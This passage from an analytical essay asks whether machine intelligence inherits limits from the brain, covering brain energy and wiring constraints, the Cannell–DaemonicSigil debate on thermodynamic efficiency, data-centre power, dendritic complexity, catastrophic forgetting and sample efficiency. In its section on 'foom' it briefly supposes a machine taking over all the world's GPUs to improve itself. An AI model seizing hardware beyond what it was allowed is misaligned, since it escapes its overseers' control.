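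A plateau in how well networks predict brain activity may reflect the limits of the measurements as much as those of the networks, since the recordings cover limited sets of neurons and images. A decline is harder to explain this way. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) reported a decline in three experiments. The more accurate recent networks were on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the worse they predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex. The networks relied on different image features from those the cortex encoded. But when Linsley and colleagues added a training routine that pushed networks towards the features people use, accuracy and brain prediction could rise together. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) later reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not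 mean better models of biology* that alignment with primate vision has reached a plateau, and in some cases declines, as networks approach or exceed human accuracy.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared language models of eight sizes with the brain's language areas over the course of training. The models' match to the brain tracked their learning of grammar and other formal rules more closely than their growth in world knowledge and reasoning. Once models surpassed human proficiency in language, better next-word prediction no longer went with a closer match to the brain.

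This evidence is a difficulty for the inherited-limits version of the argument, which depends most on AI systems resembling the brain at and beyond human performance, close to where the two diverge. But the evidence covers only narrow abilities, and a machine that recognises objects better than people do may still have a brain-like limit elsewhere.

AI systems may also resemble the brain in their overall organisation, which scores for single brain areas would miss. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. In global workspace theory, many specialised mental processes run in parallel, and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them at once. In people that shared space is narrow, and we can hold only a few items in mind together. If a language model had a workspace for the same reason we do, and if its narrowness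 were part of how it worked, this would be a better candidate for an inherited limit than anything in the history of the field. But a structure that only distributes information widely need not have the same capacity as the human workspace.

### What the premise can bear

A machine inherits a limit from the brain only if some property of the brain causes the limit, the machine also has that property, and nothing else about the machine cancels its effect. Deriving a machine's design from the brain does not establish any of these conditions. As the digital computer shows, two systems with a common origin may have kept different features of it.

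Similar representations in a network and a brain are some evidence that the two share a property, but that property often comes from the task. For example, a network and a visual cortex may both come to detect edges because edges help tell objects apart. A limit that came from the images a system learned from would affect any learner that had only those images, whether or not its design was inspired by the brain, and different data might remove it.

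The remaining kind of resemblance is shared mechanism, and the clearest example is that brains and artificial neural networks both store what they learn in the strengths of connections. This could limit both, because when one connection contributes to many memories, changing it for one memory can disturb the others, whatever the connections are made of. But this shared property is a much weaker premise than the claim that artificial neural networks copy the design of the brain. A defender of the inherited-limits version must derive a ceiling at human level from it, or find another shared property that imposes one.

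## Which of the brain's limits carry over to machines

The physics of the brain might contain such a shared property. Biologists know much about what keeps brains from growing larger or working faster. The inherited-limits version is true only if at least one of these constraints has a cause that also operates in computers and stops them near human level.

### What holds brains back

A person's brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but burns 20 per cent of the calories the body uses at rest, and a newborn's burns 65 per cent, according to Scientific American. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel explains in the article that the great apes use all the calories they can gather to sustain big bodies and brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons, and must forage for up to eight hours a day. She believes that our ancestors raised the limit from about 40 billion neurons to at least 86 billion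 by learning to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available.

Communication between neurons takes four fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses, and it gets harder as brains grow. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), a paper on how brains reorganise to support higher intelligence, cites a rule that holds across 59 species of mammal. The volume of white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, grows as the volume of grey matter, which holds the cell bodies, raised to the power 1.23. A brain with ten times the grey matter therefore has about 17 times the white matter. The volume of white matter is less than 7 per cent of that of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, and nearly 80 per cent in whales and elephants. The paper attributes this to geometry, because the grey matter of the cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick and its long-distance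 connections have to run through the volume underneath.

Doubling the width of an axon, a neuron's output fibre, doubles its energy use but speeds up its pulses by only about 40 per cent. Larger brains instead limit their connections. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a study of 14 primate species, found sparser long-range connections and longer communication paths in the larger brains. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that a primate has less white matter than a rodent with a similar number of cortical neurons, and that a smaller fraction of the primate's neurons are connected through it.

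Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but they would also be noisier. A neuron produces its pulses by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein gates in its membrane, and heat alone can open or close a single gate. The signal is reliable only when many gates act together, and a thin axon has few. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred. Simon Laughlin, a University of Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, concludes that axons in the grey matter are close to the physical limit on how thin they can be.

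Laughlin himself doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, so the previous point is weaker support than it sounds for the opening premise of the inherited-limits version, that constraints keep the brain's intelligence from rising far above the present human level. He expects diminishing returns, with each addition of resources bringing less improvement. How far improvement goes then depends on the resources available, and an animal that must find its own food has far fewer than a technology company.

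Werbos and Wack add that brains have sometimes reorganised to get around a rising demand for resources. They describe four architectures, named after rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins). They attribute the step from rodent to primate to a change in wiring, and the step to humans to a change in the cells. In an earlier study of ten mammals, nine packed ion channels into certain large cortical neurons according to a common rule. Humans were the exception, with far fewer channels of some kinds than the rule predicts. Neurons with fewer channels use less energy, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the human brain uses the energy saved for long-range wiring. Cetaceans have a differently layered cortex, and a pilot whale's contains about 37 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a human's.

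The channel counts are measurements, but the reinvestment of the savings is a conjecture. The evidence for the cetacean level is almost entirely anatomical, since nobody has recorded from a cetacean's brain during complex behaviour. Werbos and Wack also say they are ranking architectures, not intelligence, so their scheme cannot show that any brain has reached the limit of what brains can do. If they are right about the reorganisations, evolution has loosened this limit more than once, even though it could only modify animals that were already viable. They also point out that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century while the brain stayed biologically the same. The brain's physical design therefore did not fix whatever those scores measure.

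### The limits compared

The table sets each limit beside its counterpart in a neural network that runs on ordinary digital chips.

| Limit on the brain | Biological cause | Does it hold on digital hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | An animal must eat enough to supply about 20 watts | No fixed budget; the operator can buy more electricity |
| Heat | Blood must carry heat away from tissue that tolerates little warming | Partly; chips overheat too, but engineers can spread them out and cool them harder |
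| Wiring volume | Long fibres take up a growing share of a larger brain | Partly; links cost space, money and energy, but need not fit in a head |
| Conduction speed | Pulses travel at up to about 100 metres a second | Much looser; electrical signals travel at roughly half the speed of light |
| Firing rate | Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second | Much looser for single operations, at about a billion a second; less so for a whole large network |
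| Noise in small parts | Heat flips ion channels at random | Yes, in principle; very small transistors also become unreliable |
| Skull size | A baby's head must pass through the birth canal | No |
| Lifespan | Ageing and death end a person's learning | No; stored weights do not age, and training can resume |
| No copying | What a person has learned lies in the synapses of one brain | No; a computer can copy the weights exactly |

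The last two rows matter more than they may seem to, because they show a limit on brains that software doesn't have. A surgeon's skill takes decades to acquire and disappears when she dies, and she can pass it on only by teaching, which takes her students decades too. An engineer who has trained a network once can run it on a thousand machines the same afternoon. The copies share every mistake, however, so they are less useful for catching errors than a thousand surgeons who trained separately.

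A lifetime also bounds how much a person can experience. At five words a second for 64 years, somebody would take in about 10 billion words, and large language models train on far more. (How much each learner gets out of a word is a separate question, and there people have the advantage.)

The rows on speed need more caution. A chip that performs one operation a million times faster than a neuron does not run a brain-sized network a million times faster. The reason is central to the most detailed argument that the brain is hard to outperform.

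### Cannell's case for the efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in deep learning and chip programming, set out this argument in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay widely debated among people who write about AI risk. He holds that the brain lies near a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he gives the example of cars, since a heavier car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel. Engineers in a young field can often improve everything at once because their designs are still far from the frontier, while in a mature field each improvement makes something else worse.

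The debate starts from a result by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The human body is at about 310 K, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At that energy per erasure, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving a pulse about once a second, so it performs around 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, which is also Cannell's figure. That is enough energy for about 70 million erasures per synaptic event.

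The brain looks extremely wasteful by this measure, but a synaptic event may involve much more than one erasure, so the ratio of 70 million does not measure waste directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Cannell is answering, reached a similar verdict from the ions that neurons have to pump after each pulse, putting the brain at about half a million times below the thermodynamic limit. Jared Kaplan, a physicist consulted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed how loose bounds of this kind are. An analogy in the notes is using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election.

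Cannell attributes most of the gap to three sources of extra energy use. One is reliability. The Landauer minimum at body temperature is about 0.019 electronvolts (eV). By Cannell's figures, a bit that uses only about that much energy comes out wrong 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to about 1 per cent. Reliable switching takes about 1 eV, some fifty times the minimum.

More precise operations take more energy. Cannell treats a synaptic event as a multiplication, and he assumes that the more precise synapses work to about 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. The brain represents each level by a quantity of charged particles, which varies randomly. With N particles the variation is roughly √N, so about √N levels can be distinguished, and 256 levels require 256², or about 65,000 particles. Cannell's own calculation gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication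 takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and 10¹⁴ multiplications a second need 0.16 watts. Allowing for uncertainty in the number of operations, he puts the total at 0.1 to 1 watt.

The rest of the energy goes to wiring. Cannell estimates that sending one bit reliably along an ordinary wire, or an axon, uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. His figures imply that the brain has around 10¹⁸ nanometres of fibre, or a million kilometres. At ten bits a second, this wiring would use 10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt, or a tenth of that if the signals can be less reliable.

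By this account, synapses and wiring together would need between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, and textbooks usually say 20, so the brain uses between five and a hundred times the minimum for a machine of its kind, far below 70 million times. The result is sensitive to the assumed precision, because each extra bit doubles the number of levels and quadruples the number of particles. At 5 bits, about the average that researchers have measured in the hippocampus, the same reasoning requires only about 1,000 particles. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the total. Lower precision would also not remove the energy needed for wiring.

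#### Why a faster chip does not give a faster mind

Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why the brain is slow. In a given circuit, power use rises in proportion to speed. If a machine equivalent to the brain used 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, it would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps and 10 megawatts at a billion. With a fixed amount of power, a designer has to choose between a huge, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks a learning machine does better with the huge memory, because it has to store what it learns.

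Computers have to move more data than the brain does. A synapse both stores a number and multiplies by it, so the number doesn't have to move. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most neural networks, keeps most of its numbers in separate memory a few centimetres away. To simulate one step of a brain-sized network, it would have to fetch about 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres, or 3 × 10⁷ nanometres. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, that takes 3,000 joules, so a hundred steps a second would take 300 kilowatts just to read the memory. The brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about ten thousand times fewer neurons than connections.

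Engineers reduce how often numbers must be fetched from memory by using each one many times. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's own pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About a thousand GPUs would hold the network, and they could then run a thousand copies of it at once, each using about a kilowatt. The hardware's speed would then yield many minds at human pace rather than a single very fast one.

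Cannell goes further and argues that no machine on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate. People recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, and each processing step in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest steps possible. That is plausible for vision, but he extends it to thought in general because the cortex is a general learning system, which is a large extrapolation from one well-studied ability. Proving a theorem over three weeks takes many more than a hundred steps, and the evidence from vision doesn't rule out a different method that needs fewer.

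### The reply, and what Cannell concedes

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, contests each of Cannell's three energy requirements. On reliability, DaemonicSigil distinguishes the energy used to represent a bit from the energy wasted in erasing it. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can, in principle, recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit was.

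On precision, DaemonicSigil replies that a machine doesn't have to multiply using large numbers of noisy particles. Digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, at about 0.02 eV each, so the minimum energy required is about 0.32 eV, while Cannell's method requires thousands of eV. As for wiring, there is no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and one could even recover the energy that set it moving. Light and superconductors can also carry signals without the losses of ordinary wires.

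Cannell answers that he was describing conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and the machines people know how to build. These computers do turn all of a bit's energy into heat. Reversible computers would recover that energy, but they may never be practical at room temperature, and hardly anyone is working on them. He also says that the figure of 0.32 eV ignores the many switches and short wires inside any real multiplier. But when another commenter called the phrase "near thermodynamic limits" misleading, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

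DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument about thermodynamics, and the concession matters because a limit that follows from the laws of physics would bind every possible machine, while a limit on conventional hardware is a practical ceiling that lasts only as long as engineers keep building that way. How long that will be is uncertain. The physicist David Wolpert supports Cannell on this point, reporting in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. He also thinks the brain's high energy costs give some reason to presume that evolution has optimised it heavily. Jess Riedel, another physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). These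 views are compatible, since the brain could be very good for something that evolution built out of cells and still be far from what physics permits.

### What the efficiency argument is for

Cannell argues against "foom", a scenario in which a machine about as capable as a person improves itself within hours or days until it is orders of magnitude more capable. That would require a sudden and enormous gain in hardware, software or both. If the brain is already near the frontier for conventional hardware, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the easy gains, and further progress will depend on building more chips, which takes time. People sometimes use this argument to support a ceiling at human level, but Cannell rejects that conclusion.

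Cannell estimates that training a machine of human ability might take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that all the high-end GPUs in the world when he wrote could perform about 10²⁶ a day. If the higher figure is right and the next level of ability takes ten times as much, a machine that took over all those chips would need ten days to reach it. At the lower figure, it might climb three levels within a week. The stock of chips has since grown a great deal. Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs worldwide, while according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, a single site had the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in June 2025. This growth has loosened the bound on speed, as Cannell said would happen as hardware improved.

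None of this counts against machine general intelligence, which Cannell expects to arrive and to transform the world through fast but mostly smooth progress. *Brain Efficiency* ends by calculating that the world's electricity could support billions of artificial minds at a kilowatt each, and perhaps a trillion if hardware reaches the brain's 10 watts. When a commenter said his essays seemed to claim that AI could never reach extreme superhuman levels because people are already near the cap, Cannell replied that he certainly did not believe that.

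Cannell thinks the most efficient machines will resemble brains, with memory and processing in the same place. This only partly supports the inherited-limits version, because he expects engineers to arrive at brain-like designs by pursuing performance per watt, and he sees the resemblance to the brain as a reason to expect success.

### Efficiency per watt and total capability

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine can ever do much more with a watt than the brain does, that would not mean machines stop at human level, because they aren't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A commenter on Cannell's first essay in the exchange, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argued that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory.

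Factories of roughly this kind exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The same power could run about 52 million brains at 20 watts each. Colossus 2, second at about 946 megawatts, could power about 47 million.

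These are estimates of capacity, and a site does not always run at full power or on a single task. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put New Carlisle between 37 and 73 million brains. More importantly, today's chips do less per watt than the brain, at least on work that suits brains. At Cannell's kilowatt per copy, New Carlisle could run about a million brain-sized networks. On the pessimistic assumption that each copy had to read its own memory at 300 kilowatts, it could run about 3,500, which is still far more than one.

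The comparison shows that energy does not limit machines to human-level intelligence. It cannot show that a data centre is as intelligent as a million people, or intelligent at all, since the same power could run many millions of pocket calculators. A million minds of ordinary ability also do not add up to one of extraordinary ability. A defender of the inherited-limits version could therefore argue instead that more hardware gives only more minds of the same quality. But that is a claim about what a larger network can learn, rather than about energy, skull size or axons, so it needs evidence about learning.

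Electricity is also cheap enough that its cost would not hold machines to the brain's energy budget. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a machine that draws one kilowatt costs about 880 dollars a year. An ape whose brain needed fifty times as much energy would starve, but a company could easily pay that bill for a machine that did an engineer's work.

### Limits that could remain

Computers share some of the brain's limits, above all the difficulty of moving information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which compares brains and computers by how fast they communicate, points out that the usual measures of computing speed count operations but leave out the time, space and wiring needed to bring data to them. Energy use also limits how much better chips can help. Cannell cites an estimate that the last generation of conventional transistors could be a hundred times as densely packed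 as those of 2021 but only about three times as energy-efficient. A GPU built from them would draw some 10 kilowatts at full activity, which he considers unrealistic, so heat would stop engineers from using all the transistors they could fit.

Werbos and Wack see a direct parallel between white matter and the transformer. In both, they argue, communication takes up resources faster than computation does as the system grows, until it blocks further expansion. Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves about a million comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens about a hundred million. The parallel is loose, because white matter grows with the size of the brain, while the computation needed for attention grows with the length of the input. Werbos and Wack also list ways around this limit that engineers already use. One is sparse attention, which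 skips most of the comparisons, much as a large primate brain leaves most distant regions unconnected. Another is to replace attention with a design that needs less additional computation as the input gets longer.

Delay is harder to avoid, because no signal can travel faster than light. Fibres between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds to more than 15 to carry a pulse. In 15 milliseconds, a neuron firing at its top rate could fire about 15 times. A signal travelling at half the speed of light would cross a kilometre-wide data centre in about 7 microseconds, not counting delays in the switches along the way. That is about 2,000 times shorter than the brain's 15 milliseconds, but a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes nearly 7,000 cycles in that time. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre therefore has much longer delays than the brain.

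These delays limit how closely the parts of a very large machine can work together, and they favour designs that do most of their work locally and communicate seldom. The limit is severe when a machine fills a building and its parts need one another's results at every step. A brain-sized network on a thousand GPUs would fit in one corner of the building, where the delays are even shorter.

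## What artificial networks leave out of the brain

The argument that missing parts limit machine intelligence holds only if general intelligence depends on a feature of the brain that artificial networks lack and engineers have no practical way to replace. The simplicity of the artificial neuron is one of the weaker candidates, although it sounds like the most damaging omission.

### The single neuron

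An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs as if they all arrived at one place, so neuroscientists call it a point neuron. A real neuron collects its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, and its response depends on where on a branch they arrive and in what order. Much of this sensitivity comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel at excitatory synapses that lets through much more current when the membrane around it is already excited. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether nearby synapses have been active in the last few tens of milliseconds, and inputs clustered on one branch can produce a response much larger than their sum.

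To measure how much the point neuron leaves out, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large excitatory cell of the cortex. They sent random pulses to synapses all over the simulated cell's dendrites, recorded when it fired, and trained each network to predict the firing from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. They used temporal convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along a stretch of recent input. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well, but one hidden layer was enough when the NMDA receptors were removed from the simulation.

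In the 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues, the rat cell needed seven layers of 128 units. A much simpler model neuron, which only sums its inputs with a leak and fires at a threshold, needed a single hidden unit. One branch with nine synapses needed only four hidden units, so the NMDA effect is modest on a small scale, and the depth seems to come from many such branches interacting. According to *In the Spotlight*, an article from ELSC, the brain research centre where the team works, simulating the neuron took around 600 to 900 point neurons.

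Beniaguev and colleagues warn that the size of their deep convolutional network is only an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because a smaller network might imitate the neuron as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller one. It has about 20 internal values that fade over time, as voltages and chemical concentrations in a cell do. A small network combines the inputs nonlinearly to update these values. This design matched the simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A version that first summed neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000.

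Both designs imitated the same cell, so most of that difference reflects how poorly a convolutional network suits the task. But removing the nonlinear step from Spieler and colleagues' model made its predictions much worse, so dendrites do compute something that a point neuron does not.

A neuron also cannot learn everything that the network imitating it could. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that, in their model, only the weights of the input layer correspond to synapses that change with experience. The weights in the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. An engineer can retrain all seven layers of the network to recognise handwriting, but the cell can adjust only the synapses that the first layer represents.

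#### Human and rat neurons

Segev's group has since examined whether human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026 under the title *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. An earlier preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes the methods. This time the team used the same network architecture throughout, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it predicted each of 24 simulated neurons, 12 from each species.

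Their measure of accuracy was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. Pick one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not. The AUC is the probability that the network rates firing as more likely in the first. They converted it into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. One human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex had an AUC of 0.99277. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.23, and half the base-10 logarithm of 7.23 is the index, 0.43. A comparable rat neuron had an AUC of 0.99763 and an index of 0.19. The index averaged 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells, and the human and rat scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the group's data release, do not overlap.

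The index magnifies small differences, since the three-layer network predicted all 24 cells with an AUC above 0.99. A network can score this high and still miss some pulses, because each cell fired only about once a second and nearly all the milliseconds being ranked are silent. The index values also depend on which network is used to imitate the cells, as Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge, although the ranking held when they tried two and seven layers on some of the cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of such models, likewise reports that a human cell was harder to predict than a rat cell at every network depth compared.

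Two properties accounted for most of the difference. Human neurons have larger dendritic trees, and total dendritic area alone explained 74 per cent of the variation in the index. Human NMDA receptors also respond more steeply to voltage. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear. The simulated dendrites lacked the voltage-sensitive sodium and calcium channels found in real ones, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

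The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, says that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals", but the 24 cells came only from people and rats. These two species differ in almost everything that might matter to intelligence, including the number of neurons, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes people more intelligent. Comparing many species, including some with complex neurons and modest abilities, would provide much better evidence.

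#### Why imitation is the wrong test

Even if human neurons are as complex as the study suggests, it does not follow that a thinking machine needs units like them, because how hard a device is to imitate is a poor guide to how hard its job is to do. Predicting every drip of a water clock would take an enormous calculation, but a quartz watch keeps better time without it. The networks imitating these neurons had to reproduce the millisecond at which a cell fired in response to random input. Nobody knows how much of that detail the brain uses, and ELSC leaves the question to future work.

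The experiments also provide evidence against the premise that nothing can substitute for the missing part. Enough ordinary artificial units together reproduced the cell's behaviour closely, though not perfectly, as the universal approximation theorem would suggest. The question is then how many parameters are needed to imitate the brain's neurons. At 8,000 parameters each, imitating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the cortex. At 10 million each, it would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷, about a thousand times as many. Both figures are rough, since the 8,000 parameters were for a rat cell with 1,278 simulated inputs, and human cells have more. But if the lower figure is even roughly right, accounting for dendrites barely changes the usual estimate of the brain's size, which counts synapses.

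Some people who think current AI lacks something essential agree that the missing element is not cellular detail. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) proposes a theory of mind based on sparse binary codes and argues that cognition emerges from large populations of neurons, not from the molecular behaviour of individual ones. He thinks current AI lacks energy efficiency and continuous learning. Learning is central to his argument because he defines general intelligence by how quickly a system can pick up any new skill.

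### Learning without forgetting

People keep learning throughout their lives, and new learning seldom erases what they already knew. This ability is called continual learning, and standard networks are bad at it. A unit with two weights and no bias, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. If it is then trained on a second task, to output 0 for (1, 0), gradient descent changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero and so the slope for w₂ is zero too. Once w₁ falls to 0, the unit does the second task correctly but outputs 0.5 on the first.

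The unit had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 would have satisfied them, and training on the two examples in alternation would have found those weights. It forgot the old example because the training program followed only the slope for the new one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in larger networks in 1989, and researchers have since called it catastrophic forgetting.

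The brain seems to keep new learning from erasing old knowledge partly through replay, in which the hippocampus rehearses past experience. Engineers can do the same by storing old examples and mixing them with new ones, and DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system used a version of this. But replay takes extra computation, and a company that wants to add a week's news to a large language model without damaging it may have to retrain it on a good deal of old text. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) introduced another approach, which estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This works for a while, but each new task leaves fewer weights free to change.

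Networks trained on one task after another can lose the ability to learn new tasks as well as forget old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent near the beginning to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. They fixed this by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. The remedy takes little computation and needed no new kind of neuron, though the tasks were very simple compared with what a person learns at work.

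In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy for forgetting in language models. They taught a model new facts and checked how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. When training could adjust every weight, the model's score fell by 89 per cent. They then used a model with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by 11 per cent. Losing 11 per cent every day would still be ruinous, but the result shows that forgetting depends heavily on where training puts new knowledge.

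Most deployed chatbots avoid the problem by not learning while people use them. Their weights stay fixed, and developers release a new version every few months. In the meantime, a chatbot can use whatever is in its input, including notes it has written to a file, much as a person with amnesia can rely on a diary. This works well for facts but less well for skills. A surgeon, for example, could not fully describe her skills in writing, and reading her description would not be enough to acquire them.

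It is not obvious whether general intelligence needs continual learning. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on neuroscience and deep learning described earlier, writes in the magazine Asterisk that no current AI can learn fully continuously, and that many AI researchers think this is unnecessary because a large enough model may already contain enough knowledge. That might be true of a machine that answers questions, but it is hard to believe of one that has to do a job for years, where most of what matters is specific to the workplace and appears in no training data. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn the full range of tasks that people can learn, a network with frozen weights meets that standard only for tasks it can learn from its input.

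### Learning from little

Children have much greater sample efficiency than language models, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of experience. Children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, according to the estimate used in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words at the usual rate of three quarters of a word per token. That is about 130,000 times the upper estimate for a twelve-year-old.

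The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. Some of Llama 3's training data went toward breadth that no twelve-year-old has, including contract law, organic chemistry and many languages. A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving, as well as from words. But this extra experience cannot be the main explanation for how children learn language, since children born blind learn to talk fluently.

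The BabyLM results suggest that the gap is narrower for grammar than the raw numbers imply. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the main contest and 10 million in a smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the first year's winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and the understanding of short texts, so this doesn't mean that the winners could write a program or explain a treaty. Many entrants imitated childhood by presenting easy material before hard, but this mostly did not help.

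*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong relationship between how much computation a team used and how well its model did. A team can use more computation on the same words by training on them repeatedly, so computation can partly make up for learning less efficiently than a child does. The organisers evidently thought that so much repetition made the results uninformative about children, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data. The second round also had a contest for models that learned from pictures as well as words, and none of the entries beat the organisers' baseline models.

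Whether poor sample efficiency limits a machine depends on how much data is available. There is enough English prose to train a machine that needs 130,000 times as much text as a child. But a disease with forty known patients provides too little data for such a machine, and an engineer cannot collect a million examples of how one particular factory breaks down. In these cases the machine must rely on what it has learned from other data. Large models can learn some new tasks from a few examples in their input, but how far this ability extends is a question about scaling.

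Whether extra data can make up for poor efficiency depends on the definition of intelligence. It can if only performance counts, but not on Chollet's standard, which measures efficiency itself. Two people may therefore agree on every number in this section and still disagree about whether a missing part has been replaced.

#### What evolution could have stored

A common defence of artificial networks is that children do not start from nothing. Evolution prepared the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the fair comparison with a model's training might be evolution and childhood together. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued that most of what animals do depends on circuits they are born with, which make the behaviour possible or very easy to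 learn, rather than on clever learning methods used during their lives.

But the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. It has about three billion pairs of letters at two bits each, or six billion bits (750 megabytes). A list of the cortex's connections would have to identify a target among 86 billion neurons for each of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At about 36 bits per target, the list would need some 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 900,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck, and infers that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain rather than the wiring itself.

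This limits the defence, because the child cannot have inherited anything like the contents of 11 trillion words through evolution. Whatever the child did inherit takes up less storage space than a film, and could include a good brain layout, good learning rules and some way of directing what the young brain learns.

### The brain's own teacher

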